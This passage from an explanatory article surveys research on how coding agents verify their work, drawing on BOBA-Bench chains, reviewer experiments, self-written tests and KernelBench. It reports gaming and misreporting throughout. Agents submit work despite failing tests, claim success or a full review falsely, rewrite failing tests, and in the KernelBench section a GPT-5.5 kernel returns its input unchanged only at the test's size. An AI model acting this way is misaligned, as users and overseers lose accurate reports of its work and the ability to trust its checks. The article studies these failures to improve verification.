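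These problems are easy to confuse but have different remedies. A list of the 40 files would show that ten are unread, and a target speed or a fresh profile would show that the first shortcut wasn't enough. Neither helps with a silent miss, because the agent would already have marked everything on the list as done. A silent miss needs a check that catches the mistake.

An agent's decision to stop can depend on things unrelated to the work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too soon as it neared the limit of its context window. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers took away a tool that agents needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Perhaps the agents counted a step as finished once it was no longer their job.

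### Twenty requests in a row

The most detailed evidence on silent misses comes from BOBA-Bench, a benchmark that Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon published in November 2026. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request covers a stretch of real development in which programmers changed both the code and its tests. A Claude model wrote each request's description from the new tests, without seeing the developers' code. Models from three companies then checked that the description covered everything needed to pass the tests.

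The agent gets the requests one at a time. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent has no memory of earlier ones, but it continues working on the same code. It can write and run its own tests, and it submits when it judges that the code satisfies the request. Hidden tests then check the new behaviour and the behaviour established by earlier requests. The agent never sees the results, and it gets the next request whether or not the code passed. A chain is complete if the code passes every hidden test after the last request. Ten models made eight attempts at each chain.

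On average, the agents completed about 95% of individual requests on sound code, but only 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 67% of chains, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, completing 39%.

Within chains, the agents completed 66% to 84% of requests, a separate measure that seems to be lower than 95% mainly because old mistakes stay in the code. Across 55,545 graded requests, the agents introduced a new failure on 8.6%. On another 18.3%, they introduced no new failure, but one from an earlier request remained.

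Small failure rates are enough to explain most of the drop in success from single requests to whole chains. If a chain has had no failures so far, an agent has a 3% to 6% chance of causing the first one at each request, depending on the model. At 5%, the chance of completing all twenty requests without a failure is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 3% it is 54%, and at 6% it is 29%. The agents actually completed about 39% of chains without a failure. In roughly another 12%, something broke but worked again by the end, so about 51% of chains were working at the end.

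Regressions made up 44% of the first failures in a chain, and in 85% of those regressions the agent broke something it had built in an earlier request.

Cuadron and Gupta trace one such case in cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked GPT-5.6 for three decorators, labels written above a function that here turn it into a command. Two of them also had to work on their own. Request 9 asked that all three work together on one function. The agent, now in a new conversation, saw that the decorators were recent additions, concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and rewrote them. It tried the combined form, saw 41 tests for that part of the project pass, and reported the work complete. The hidden test for request 9 also passed. But the decorators no longer worked alone, so two tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

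Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but passing those tests was little evidence that the work was complete. When an agent's last run had passed, its submission failed the hidden tests for that request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Agents tended to test what they had written, as in cleo, so their tests didn't cover what they had overlooked.

Some silent misses were not honest mistakes of this kind. Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 misses from an earlier set of runs. In at least 43 of them, the agent submitted its work even though a test that later failed in grading was still failing the last time it appeared in the agent's own test output.

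### Building on an unnoticed mistake

Chains might also fail because agents write code that is hard to extend. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by giving each agent the same next request on two versions of a project, one written by human developers and one by the agent itself. The agent's version had passed the hidden tests at every step. Across eleven models, success on the agent's code averaged one percentage point lower than on human code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The comparison only covers steps that the agent could reach with every request passing, so it probably leaves out some of the code that is hardest to extend.

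An unnoticed mistake did much more harm. After one such mistake, five models failed the next request's tests about 18 percentage points more often on average than after a verified success, nearly tripling the failure rate.

Part of this increase occurs because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. Cuadron and Gupta therefore had three of the models attempt the same requests on the developers' code. The models failed 6% to 14% of the time, compared with 22% to 29% on the code with the mistake. The difference was 15 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, 19 for Kimi K3 and 9 for Claude Fable 5, though the difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance.

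So whether anyone had checked the code mattered much more than who wrote it. Mistakes also tended to persist. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, and those that did usually passed within one or two requests.

### Agents as reviewers

A second agent could review each change before the next request. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by giving each of the ten models 2,180 implementations to review. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was matched with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. These reviewers could write and run tests, while those in Kaddour and colleagues' study could only read the code.

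The reviewers still did badly. Seven lenient reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. Three strict reviewers, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The strict reviewers weren't much better at telling wrong implementations from correct ones, because they rejected both at similar rates. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejected about 60% of the wrong implementations and 58% of the correct ones.

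Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, but it would hardly improve a loop whose changes are already right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 changes, 950 would be right and 50 wrong. At the rates Cuadron and Gupta measured, Opus 5.5 would reject about 12 of the wrong changes and 74 of the right ones. This would raise the share of correct changes among those accepted from 95% to just under 96%, and somebody would have to deal with about 86 rejections, most of them mistaken.

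The OpenAI models also accepted more of their own wrong implementations (68% to 82%) than of other models' (37% to 52%), although they weren't told which model had written each one.

### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta then told the agents when a request had failed external verification, but not what was wrong, and gave them one round to repair their work before the next request.

In the main version of this experiment, the repair took place in a new conversation, like every other step in the chain. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained the most, from 46% to 69%, while GPT-5.6 gained only one percentage point. For seven of the ten models, the gain was too large to attribute to chance.

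The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point. The increase was 3 to 9 percentage points, though it was clear for only four models. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the increase to the new conversation, in which the agent has to understand its earlier code again before it can fix it.

A second version, run with five models, kept the whole chain in a single conversation, so the agent could still see its earlier work. Completion rose by 8 to 16 points. GPT-6 Astra went from 52% to 68%, although it had gained only three points in the main version. The two versions count completion differently, so their gains aren't strictly comparable. But the results are consistent with the idea that an agent repairs its work more easily when it can still see how it wrote it.

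Naming the failing tests helped more than repeating the bare message in new conversations. The table shows how many misses each approach repaired.

| Model | Conversation | Bare message, one round | Bare message, up to four rounds | Failing tests named, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Continued | 30.0% | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Continued | 29.5% | 52.6% | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | New | 16.8% | 28.8% | 44.5% |
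| GPT-6.1 Sol | New | 12.6% | 14.4% | 37.1% |

When the conversation continued, an agent told repeatedly that it was wrong could eventually find many of its mistakes. In a new conversation, telling GPT-6.1 Sol again hardly helped. The drawback of naming tests in the message was that agents changed more code and so broke working tests more often. In the new conversations, this happened in about 12% of the rounds with named tests, compared with 5% to 7% of the rounds in which the message said only that the agent was wrong.

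An outside check can also be wrong. In another experiment, which used 100 chains and continued conversations, Cuadron and Gupta sent the failure message after every wrong submission and after a random share of correct ones. With no false rejections, GPT-5.6 completed 60% of the chains and GPT-6 Astra 64%. When the check rejected one correct submission in ten, the models completed 58% and 64%. When it rejected half of them, the models completed 47% and 53%, only slightly more than the 44% and 49% they completed with no check.

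In these continued conversations, fewer than 2% of unnecessary repairs broke correct code, but unnecessary repairs took up about a third of all calls to the model at the highest rate of false rejections. They did more damage in new conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67% of chains there when the check rejected half of its correct submissions, compared with 76% with a perfect check and 69% with no check.

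### How far these results apply

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and many of its projects are small. A typical one had about 420 lines of code when its first chain began. Passing the tests also doesn't show that users would be satisfied or that the code is ready for production. Cuadron and Gupta add that humans have not yet reviewed the request descriptions. The projects are public, and three of the Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word. However, they didn't do measurably better on the projects they had memorised.

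Some of the failures are probably false rejections. A model that reran the code attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. If that is right, about one failure in six was not the agent's fault. Reducing a 5% failure rate by a sixth would raise the chance of completing twenty requests without a failure from 36% to about 43%. The drop from single requests to chains would be smaller, but still large.

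The benchmark also withholds the tests for earlier requests, which a real project would usually keep where the next session could run them. In a side experiment on verified code, Cuadron and Gupta left those tests in the project, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 succeeded on the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often. Both had been failing only about 6% to 7% of the time, so the tests probably prevented more than half of their failures. The tests helped partly by revealing names and conventions that the next request relied on. Even so, a team that keeps a test for every finished request should expect fewer regressions than these chains had.

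Changing the harness alone did not help. Four models repeated 58 of the chains in Codex, OpenHands and a harness called pi, and none completed more chains than it had in the main experiment's simple harness.

### False reports of success

BOBA-Bench measures whether the code is correct. Other researchers have studied what agents write about their work, which is often all a user reads.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. A wrong count of files was enough to put a report in this group, so 37% is not the share of tasks that failed. But in a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

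Most of these agents had done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user wanted to update still had its old conflicts. Another raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The web page still requested 100 results at a time, so nothing changed for the user. In both cases, tests of the edited code could pass because the problem was outside that code.

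Users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out such a problem. The agents' recorded working time had a median of 5.6 minutes and a mean of 12.7 minutes, which was raised by a few long cases.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) studied agents that were given a set of files to review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. In runs where the agent overclaimed, it was also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted. A harness could easily catch this, because it has a record of every file the agent opened.

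How often agents report false success may depend on whether anyone else can check. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent had to change a booking, an order or a phone account. In airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records, and it claimed success in 45% to 48% of its failures. In telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the phone, and the agent claimed success in 3% of its failures.

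The difference is large, but it comes from one telecom setting with 15 false claims, and the tasks differed in other ways. Advani treats it as a hypothesis for further study. The rate of false claims also varied widely by model, at 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen often argued that an action must have worked without checking.

Advani found a similar problem in older coding agents that operated apps for e-mail, music and shopping. In failed runs where the agent explicitly recorded success or failure, it recorded success 75.8% of the time. The figure excludes runs that ended without a record and two agent designs that always recorded success.

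Some models give up more often, which can make the patches they do submit more trustworthy. In Mehta's experiment, Gemini submitted a patch on only 70% of runs, the lowest rate of any model tested. But it solved 50% of the tasks, more than GPT-5, which submitted a patch on every run. About 71% of Gemini's patches were therefore correct.

Language models have had mixed success at spotting false reports. Advani asked five models to judge whether a customer-service task had succeeded. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge told them apart 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges relied too heavily on confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 83% on new tasks, but it did much worse on a type of customer service that it hadn't seen in training. When it flagged a tenth of all runs, half of the flags were false alarms.

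Yang and colleagues had better results with GPT-6 Astra. They gave it the agent's report and the full record of the work, and told it which kinds of discrepancy to look for. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. When they asked only whether the report contained any such claims, it found 60%. The same model was almost useless as a code reviewer in BOBA-Bench. Comparing a report with a record of the work seems easier than deciding whether a program is correct, at least when the model is told what to compare.

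### Lists, stop conditions and restarts

For agents that stop early, a harness can keep a list of the work that remains. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes this method for projects too long for one session. The first agent turns the request into a list of features, and agents in later sessions work through it. According to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*, the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features, all marked as failing at the start. An agent that opened the project partway through could then see how much was still missing. Without such a list, agents in later sessions had sometimes seen the existing progress and declared the whole project finished.

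According to a summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents often marked a feature complete without testing it from start to finish, as a user would. If an agent can change "failing" to "passing" on its own judgement, the feature list prevents forgotten features, but features that don't work can still be marked as passing. A harness can prevent this by letting only a test change the mark.

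A stop condition lets something other than the agent doing the work decide whether the work is finished. In Claude Code, a user can set a condition with the `/goal` command, such as all tests in a certain folder passing. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small, fast model checks the condition after every turn and starts another turn if the condition isn't met. The process ends when this model judges the condition met or impossible, or when an error needs the user's attention.

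The developer news site daily.dev points out that the second model reads the conversation but doesn't run anything. If the agent writes that the tests pass but never shows their output, the second model can't check the claim. Advani's results suggest that an agent's claim alone is a weak basis for a decision. A condition that requires the output of a named command is safer, and a script that runs the tests itself is safer still. OpenAI similarly advises users setting goals in Codex to choose one objective and one stopping condition, and to define the commands or files that prove progress.

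A stop condition can also keep an agent from stopping after a small gain, if someone can choose a sensible target speed. If nobody knows how fast the program could be, the harness can prompt the agent to keep trying within a fixed budget, as PerfAgent's controller does.

Some developers restart the agent, as Carlini did in his C compiler project. Anthropic mentions the "Ralph Wiggum" method, in which hooks or scripts keep an agent working through repeated rounds.

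Starting a new conversation doesn't help when nothing reveals the mistake. Cuadron and Gupta started new conversations with three models on code that contained a silent miss, and didn't tell them that anything was wrong. The next request failed about as often as before for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6, and 4 percentage points more often for Claude Fable 5.

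## Tests and reviews that agents produce themselves

When a request comes without tests, an agent can write its own. The loop then has tests to run, but it may still lack an oracle, because the same agent decides both what the code does and what the tests expect.

In an invented example, a library asks an agent to add late fines of 20 cents for each day after the third. The agent misreads this and starts charging on the third day, so for a book ten days late, its function returns $1.60 instead of $1.40. The agent then writes a test for that case, works out the expected fine from the same misreading, and gets $1.60 again, so the test passes. If it wrote tests the same way for books five or thirty days late, they would pass too, and the expected fines would also be 20 cents too high.

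These tests can still catch slips, such as typing 2 cents for 20. Suppose half of an agent's faulty changes come from slips and half from misreadings, and its tests catch 90% of the slips but none of the misreadings. The tests then pass 55% of all faulty changes. Even if the agent adds tests until they catch every slip, half of the faulty changes will still pass.

### How often the tests repeat the error

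*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) compared tests that models wrote after faulty code with tests they wrote independently of it. The tests written after the code detected 14% of the faults, significantly fewer than the independent tests did.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in Java, which has several types of object for holding text. A faulty function used a comparison that returns false whenever two objects have different types, even if they hold the same text. A model given this function treated this behaviour as intended and wrote a test that required it.

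Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, doesn't reveal this problem. In the same study, coverage predicted moderately well how many bugs the tests would find when models wrote the tests from correct code, but not when they wrote them from buggy code. The single test in the library example could run every line of the function.

Better inputs don't solve the problem either. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) studied faults in code written by five models. Even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour, the test suites detected at most about 30% of the faults. A test that triggers a fault detects it only if the test expects the right output, so the expected outputs were probably the main problem.

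### Asking for better tests

Programmers have many techniques for writing tests that find more bugs, so an agent might do better if a user names one. Dan Luu tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026). The agents had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, in Rust from its public specification.

Luu compared 26 prompts. The default prompt gave no instructions about testing. Most of the others named a technique or tool, and one just told the agent to make no mistakes. He also tried four skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can load while it works. Each prompt or skill had about 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at a higher setting, roughly 4,800 runs in all. A run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test. On average, 63% of runs succeeded at medium effort and 77% at the higher setting.

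No technique clearly beat the default, which scored well above average. The prompt "make no mistakes" scored higher, as did a few other prompts and one skill, but Luu could not distinguish those agents' behaviour from that of the default agent. Chance alone could produce such a ranking. If all 30 conditions had a true success rate of 70%, the best of them would still score about 7 points above that rate after 160 runs each.

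The agents' work explains why the techniques helped so little:

| Technique | What it involves | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write a failing test, then enough code to pass it, and repeat | Wrote twice as many tests, but rarely worked in small steps |
| Property-based testing | State a rule that must always hold, and let a library generate inputs that might break it | With the QuickCheck library, checked only one rule in 63 of 160 runs |
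| Fuzzing | Run the program on many generated inputs | Mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid |
| Differential testing | Run two implementations on the same inputs and compare the outputs | Never built two full implementations, and often wrote the same bug into both partial ones |
| Mutation testing | Plant small faults in the code and see whether the tests catch them | Hardly ever did it |
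| Auditing | Review the finished code for faults | Made a change after the audit in 151 of 160 runs, but often repeated the original mistake |

Fuzzing worked better in the 10 of 160 runs where agents generated inputs with the structure of real Zstd data. About half of those runs found real bugs.

The clearest example of a weak test involves a Zstd feature that splits data into four streams. A program can easily mix up their order. Many agents tested the feature with four identical streams, so any of the 24 possible orders gave the right output, whereas only the correct order would have passed with four different streams.

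Another common mistake was in the formula a + 256b + 32,512, which combines two bytes, a and b. Many agents replaced the last addition with a bitwise "or", which doesn't carry digits. The two versions give the same result whenever b is zero, so a test with a small value would pass. With a = 0 and b = 1, the right answer is 32,768, but the faulty version gives 32,512. Some agents used a solver to prove facts about this calculation and still wrote the wrong formula.

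When Luu told agents to use Rust's built-in test framework, they wrote twice as many tests at medium effort but produced no more correct programs. Most of the extra tests either didn't cover the risky parts of the format or had the wrong expected results.

Luu's own skill scored highest, though the lead could be due to chance. Agents using it were told to list likely mistakes and misreadings before coding, then choose test inputs that would give different results under different readings. Agents were good at identifying the risks. In one run, the agent noted that it might read a stream of bits in the wrong direction, worked out the answer independently and audited the code. But its test input was the same forwards and backwards, so the test passed even though the program had that bug.

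Luu repeated the experiment with a newer model in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, and over 99% of the medium-effort runs produced a fully correct Zstd program. The agents also used the techniques better. For example, those asked to fuzz now generated structured inputs and found real bugs. But the task had become too easy to show whether using the techniques better made the programs more correct.

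Luu therefore tried two harder tasks. The default again did well on IMAP, a set of rules for reading e-mail from a server, though some techniques did slightly better at a higher cost. On Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, many techniques beat the default. But each condition had only 25 runs, and he thinks the default runs may have been unlucky. Test-driven development did poorly on Pandoc, as it had with the older model on Zstd.

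### Evidence in performance pull requests

Agents can also supply their own evidence that a change makes a program faster. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, examined 1,130 performance pull requests by agents and 1,130 by people. These came from public GitHub projects and ran through June 1, 2026, with equal numbers from each group in every week. In a smaller pilot study, the researchers had found that agents gave evidence less often than people. In the larger sample, the two groups did so about equally often:

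| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that report evidence of a gain | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Main evidence is reasoning from the code alone | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Main evidence is a benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Main evidence is a profile | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Evidence includes at least one performance figure | 50.9% | 52.4% |

The last four rows cover only pull requests that report evidence. About 42% of all pull requests in each group included both evidence and a performance figure.

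Agents have caught up with people in their use of benchmarks. In the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of the agents' pull requests that reported any evidence, compared with 49.4% of people's. A year later, the figures were 60.1% for agents and 58.7% for people.

People and agents both often left out the downsides of a change. Programs can save time by storing results for reuse, but this usually takes more memory. Of 96 pull requests that reported a measured speed gain from storing results this way, only 17 also reported that memory use got worse. People were less likely to give evidence for simple clean-ups than for other performance changes, whereas agents gave it about equally often for both. Agents may therefore include evidence routinely, whether or not a change needs it.

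Peng and colleagues used language models to classify the evidence and didn't run any of the code. They warn that agents may have learned to write plausible benchmark reports without measuring more carefully. Project maintainers accepted 54.4% of pull requests from agents and 73.3% of those from people, but this gap could have many causes besides the quality of the evidence.

### How the Claude Code team checks its code

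Some developers are much more positive about checks that agents write. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, argues that agents have made good tests easy to write, and that a team with such tests can run dozens or hundreds of agents at once. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. Anthropic makes and sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in presenting this way of working as a success.

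Osmani recommends three kinds of test. End-to-end tests go through a whole task as a user would, such as putting an item in a cart and paying for it. They are hard to pass if the feature is broken, and a good one also shows the agent which step failed. Property-based tests use generated inputs, so the agent can't choose only examples that suit its code. Differential tests compare an old system with its replacement on real or randomly generated inputs. Osmani advises ignoring irrelevant differences, such as spacing, and keeping a list of approved changes.

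Only the differential test automatically gets its expected results from outside the agent. An end-to-end test of the library program could return a book ten days late, check for $1.60 on the screen, and pass. Whether a property-based test catches the fault depends on which rule the agent chooses. The faulty function satisfies the rule that a longer delay never lowers the fine, but it breaks the rule that a book three days late has no fine.

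Osmani gives an example of a property to test: encoding data and then decoding it should return the original. An agent that writes both the encoder and the decoder can make the same mistake in each. If it writes the four Zstd streams in the wrong order and reads them back in that order, a test of this property passes, but other Zstd programs can't read the file correctly.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how the team combines tests with other checks. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests and shows their output, and a second agent reviews the change in a new conversation. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. Any unresolved finding blocks the change. A classifier then sets the number of required human approvals at zero, one or two, depending on the risk. Anthropic's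 employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off or undo a faulty change.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the agents' own checks contributed, because people, automated builds and gradual releases also caught faults. The share also leaves out faulty changes that nobody noticed. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes.

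In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) objects that every AI reviewer in this process is the same model that wrote the code. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and reported a serious bug in 29 of them. This suggests a different model can notice bugs that Claude misses, but another review by Claude might have found some of them too. The second model may also have raised false alarms, as strict reviewers often did in BOBA-Bench.

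Reviews can also go on too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. One reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

### When self-made checks carry weight

A test that an agent writes is much stronger evidence if its expected result comes from a source other than the agent. For example, if the library's published price list gives $1.40 for a book ten days late, a test that expects that figure would expose the misreading. The agent can still write and run the test.

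A written specification can serve this purpose, but somebody has to check that it is right and that the agent reads it correctly. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) supports basing tests on a specification, but shows that writing a correct one still requires a person. Documentation is another possible source. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that looks for bugs in Python packages by inferring rules from both code and documentation. A rule from the documentation can expose a fault that a rule inferred only from the code might repeat.

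If a test fails for the expected reason before the fix, it exercises the faulty behaviour. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a course for users, advises committing a failing test first and then asking Claude to make it pass. In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, software tester Gil Zilberfeld (2026) describes a test that was supposed to recreate a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first, but never ran the two operations at the same time.

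A failing test doesn't prove that its expected result is right. In Luu's Zstd experiment, agents told to use test-driven development had at least one failing test before writing much code in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none under the default prompt. They still did worse than average. Their tests came from their own reading of the specification, and many covered only easy cases. A bug report is more helpful because the user has said what went wrong, so the agent doesn't have to decide alone what the program should do.

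The agent must also be unable to weaken the test later. In one of Zilberfeld's builds, the agent decided seven times that a test was wrong and rewrote it. It may have been right each time, since a failure can come from the code, the test or both. But if the agent can always change a test that fails, a pass is weak evidence that the code works. Anthropic's course recommends a script that blocks edits to test files while the agent fixes the code. This works only if the tests are correct. If the user had locked the library test at $1.60, the agent could not have submitted a correct function.

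Mutation testing checks whether tests detect faults. A tool introduces a small fault into the code, such as swapping two streams, and reruns the tests. The mutation score is the share of these faults that make at least one test fail. The Zstd test with four identical streams would still pass after a swap, so a mutation tool would reveal its weakness.

The faulty library test could still score well on mutation testing. It would fail if a tool changed 20 cents to 30 or started the fines on the fifth day, because either change would alter the $1.60. Mutation testing can therefore find tests that miss changes to the code, but not tests whose expected answer is wrong. Luu's first experiment gives little evidence of how much mutation testing helps agents, because the agents rarely used it.

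Luu has found that agents write reasonable tests once somebody gives them a sensible structure to extend, although a brief instruction usually isn't enough. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, he describes a workflow with heavy testing and no code review that produced better software than any review-based workflow he had seen. This is one programmer's judgement, and he spent the first ten years of his career at a company that relied on the same kind of testing.

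## When code passes the check but fails its purpose

A check covers particular inputs and particular properties of the output, but people usually want more from code than that. Code that passes the mailing function's single test but would fail on other lists falls into one of three cases:

- An honest error is a mistake that the test doesn't reveal. For example, the new function might crash on an empty list.
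- Legitimate specialisation relies on a fact about the inputs the program will really receive. If an earlier step always converts addresses to lowercase, the function can skip that conversion and save time.
- Reward hacking relies on a fact about the check, such as the five addresses that the mailing test expects.

A reviewer often can't tell from the code alone which case applies. Skipping the lowercase conversion is a sensible specialisation in one program and an honest error in another, where the agent forgot about capitals. It is reward hacking if the agent dropped the conversion because it saw that the test had no capitals. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer has to know which inputs matter and sometimes what the agent knew.

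### Repairs that deleted the feature

Researchers ran into this problem before language models wrote patches. GenProg's developers reported that the tool, which grew out of Forrest and colleagues' evolutionary repair method, had fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches and found correct ones for only two defects.

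For 37 of the 55 defects, none of GenProg's reported patches produced the right output on the test inputs. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program exited with status zero and ignored its output. For the other 18 defects, GenProg had found patches that produced the right output on the test inputs, but for 16 of those defects the patches were still wrong.

Of 110 patches that passed, 104 simply removed functionality, either by deleting a line or block of code or by adding a statement that left a function or the program early. If a program crashes in a feature that the tests barely cover, deleting the feature makes the tests pass. Some of these deletions removed safety checks and opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for three, slightly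 better than GenProg.

GenProg changed code at random, so it could not have meant to cheat. The tests missed the errors in its wrong patches, which followed a pattern because deleting code is an easy way to satisfy a weak test. Any search that keeps whatever passes will tend to find such changes, with or without intent.

Better tests stopped GenProg from producing wrong patches but didn't help it find correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It produced no patches, probably in part because it could rarely have made the right change. The changes a later repair system could try included correct patches for 20 of the defects, and GenProg could have made only three of those patches.

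### A kernel that returned its input

A language model can read a test and write code to fit it, which GenProg could not. Kernels for graphics processors are a good example, because their speed is easy to score and their correctness is usually checked on only a few inputs. Each of the 250 problems in the benchmark KernelBench is a short program that uses PyTorch, a machine learning library, and the model has to write a kernel that computes the same thing faster. The PyTorch program serves as the oracle. The standard check runs both versions on five random inputs of one fixed size and accepts the kernel if the outputs are close, since rounding errors depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers. The model's prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, which shows their size and range.

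*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Stanford, tested seven models on these problems. Each model made five attempts at each problem, and its fastest correct kernel counted.

One problem asks for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. All the test inputs lie between 0 and 1, so ReLU doesn't change them. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns any 4,096-by-393,216 input untouched, because that is the size used in the test, and runs a proper ReLU on inputs of any other size. The kernel passed the standard check with a speedup of 374.

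This seems unlikely to be an honest error, because the model had written a working kernel and bypassed it only on the inputs that would be scored. Testing other sizes would not have exposed the bypass, since the working kernel would have run on them.

Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the sizes and changed the values. A kernel has to give correct results on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negated inputs expose the ReLU shortcut, and they caught more failures than any other version.

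The other two versions are better at catching honest errors. One kernel by GPT-5.5 computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This takes only one pass over the data, but it can lose most of the precision when the two numbers are nearly equal. The check allows an error of about 0.001. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, but it rose to 0.236 when those inputs were multiplied by 3 and to 0.089 when they were multiplied by 0.01.

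### A realistic baseline

Zhang and colleagues also changed the baseline the kernels were compared against. Recent NVIDIA processors have a mode called TF32 that multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code. KernelBench timed PyTorch with TF32 off, so a kernel could look fast just by using it.

With the new tests and TF32 turned on for PyTorch, the average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Its kernels now took about 14% longer than PyTorch on average.

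Most of the fall in speedup came from the new baseline rather than from reward hacking. On problems that chain several operations, the baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new tests then lowered it only slightly, to 0.85. The tests mattered more on single operations such as ReLU, where shortcuts are easiest. They reduced the speedup there from 1.37 to 1.17, and the baseline then reduced it to 0.90. On 14% of all problems in the benchmark, the new tests rejected a previously accepted kernel from at least one model.

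GPT-5.5 can write fast kernels despite the average of 0.88. It beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, and it averaged 1.63 on the chained operations in a different number format, BF16, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default. Memory use also matters to users, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch did.

Zhang and colleagues tested single-turn generation, in which the models wrote each kernel in one reply and never ran it. An agent that could compile, test and time its kernels would probably do better. But if the harness reported which hidden inputs had failed, the agent could also adjust its code to pass on those inputs without fixing the fault.

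### Where specialisation ends

The hidden tests do not change the data sizes, because good kernels often depend on them. On one problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop that always handles exactly 64 channels. Because the compiler knows this number in advance, it can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in the processor's fastest memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, but it would give wrong results with more than 64 channels. Zhang and colleagues accept this because programmers routinely build kernels for known sizes, but they see no similar justification for assuming that every number is positive.

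Some cases are still hard to judge under this rule. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the 453 kernels that remained faster than PyTorch after both changes. Both models flagged the same six. A manual review classified four of these as hacks and two, including the 64-channel kernel, as legitimate specialisation.

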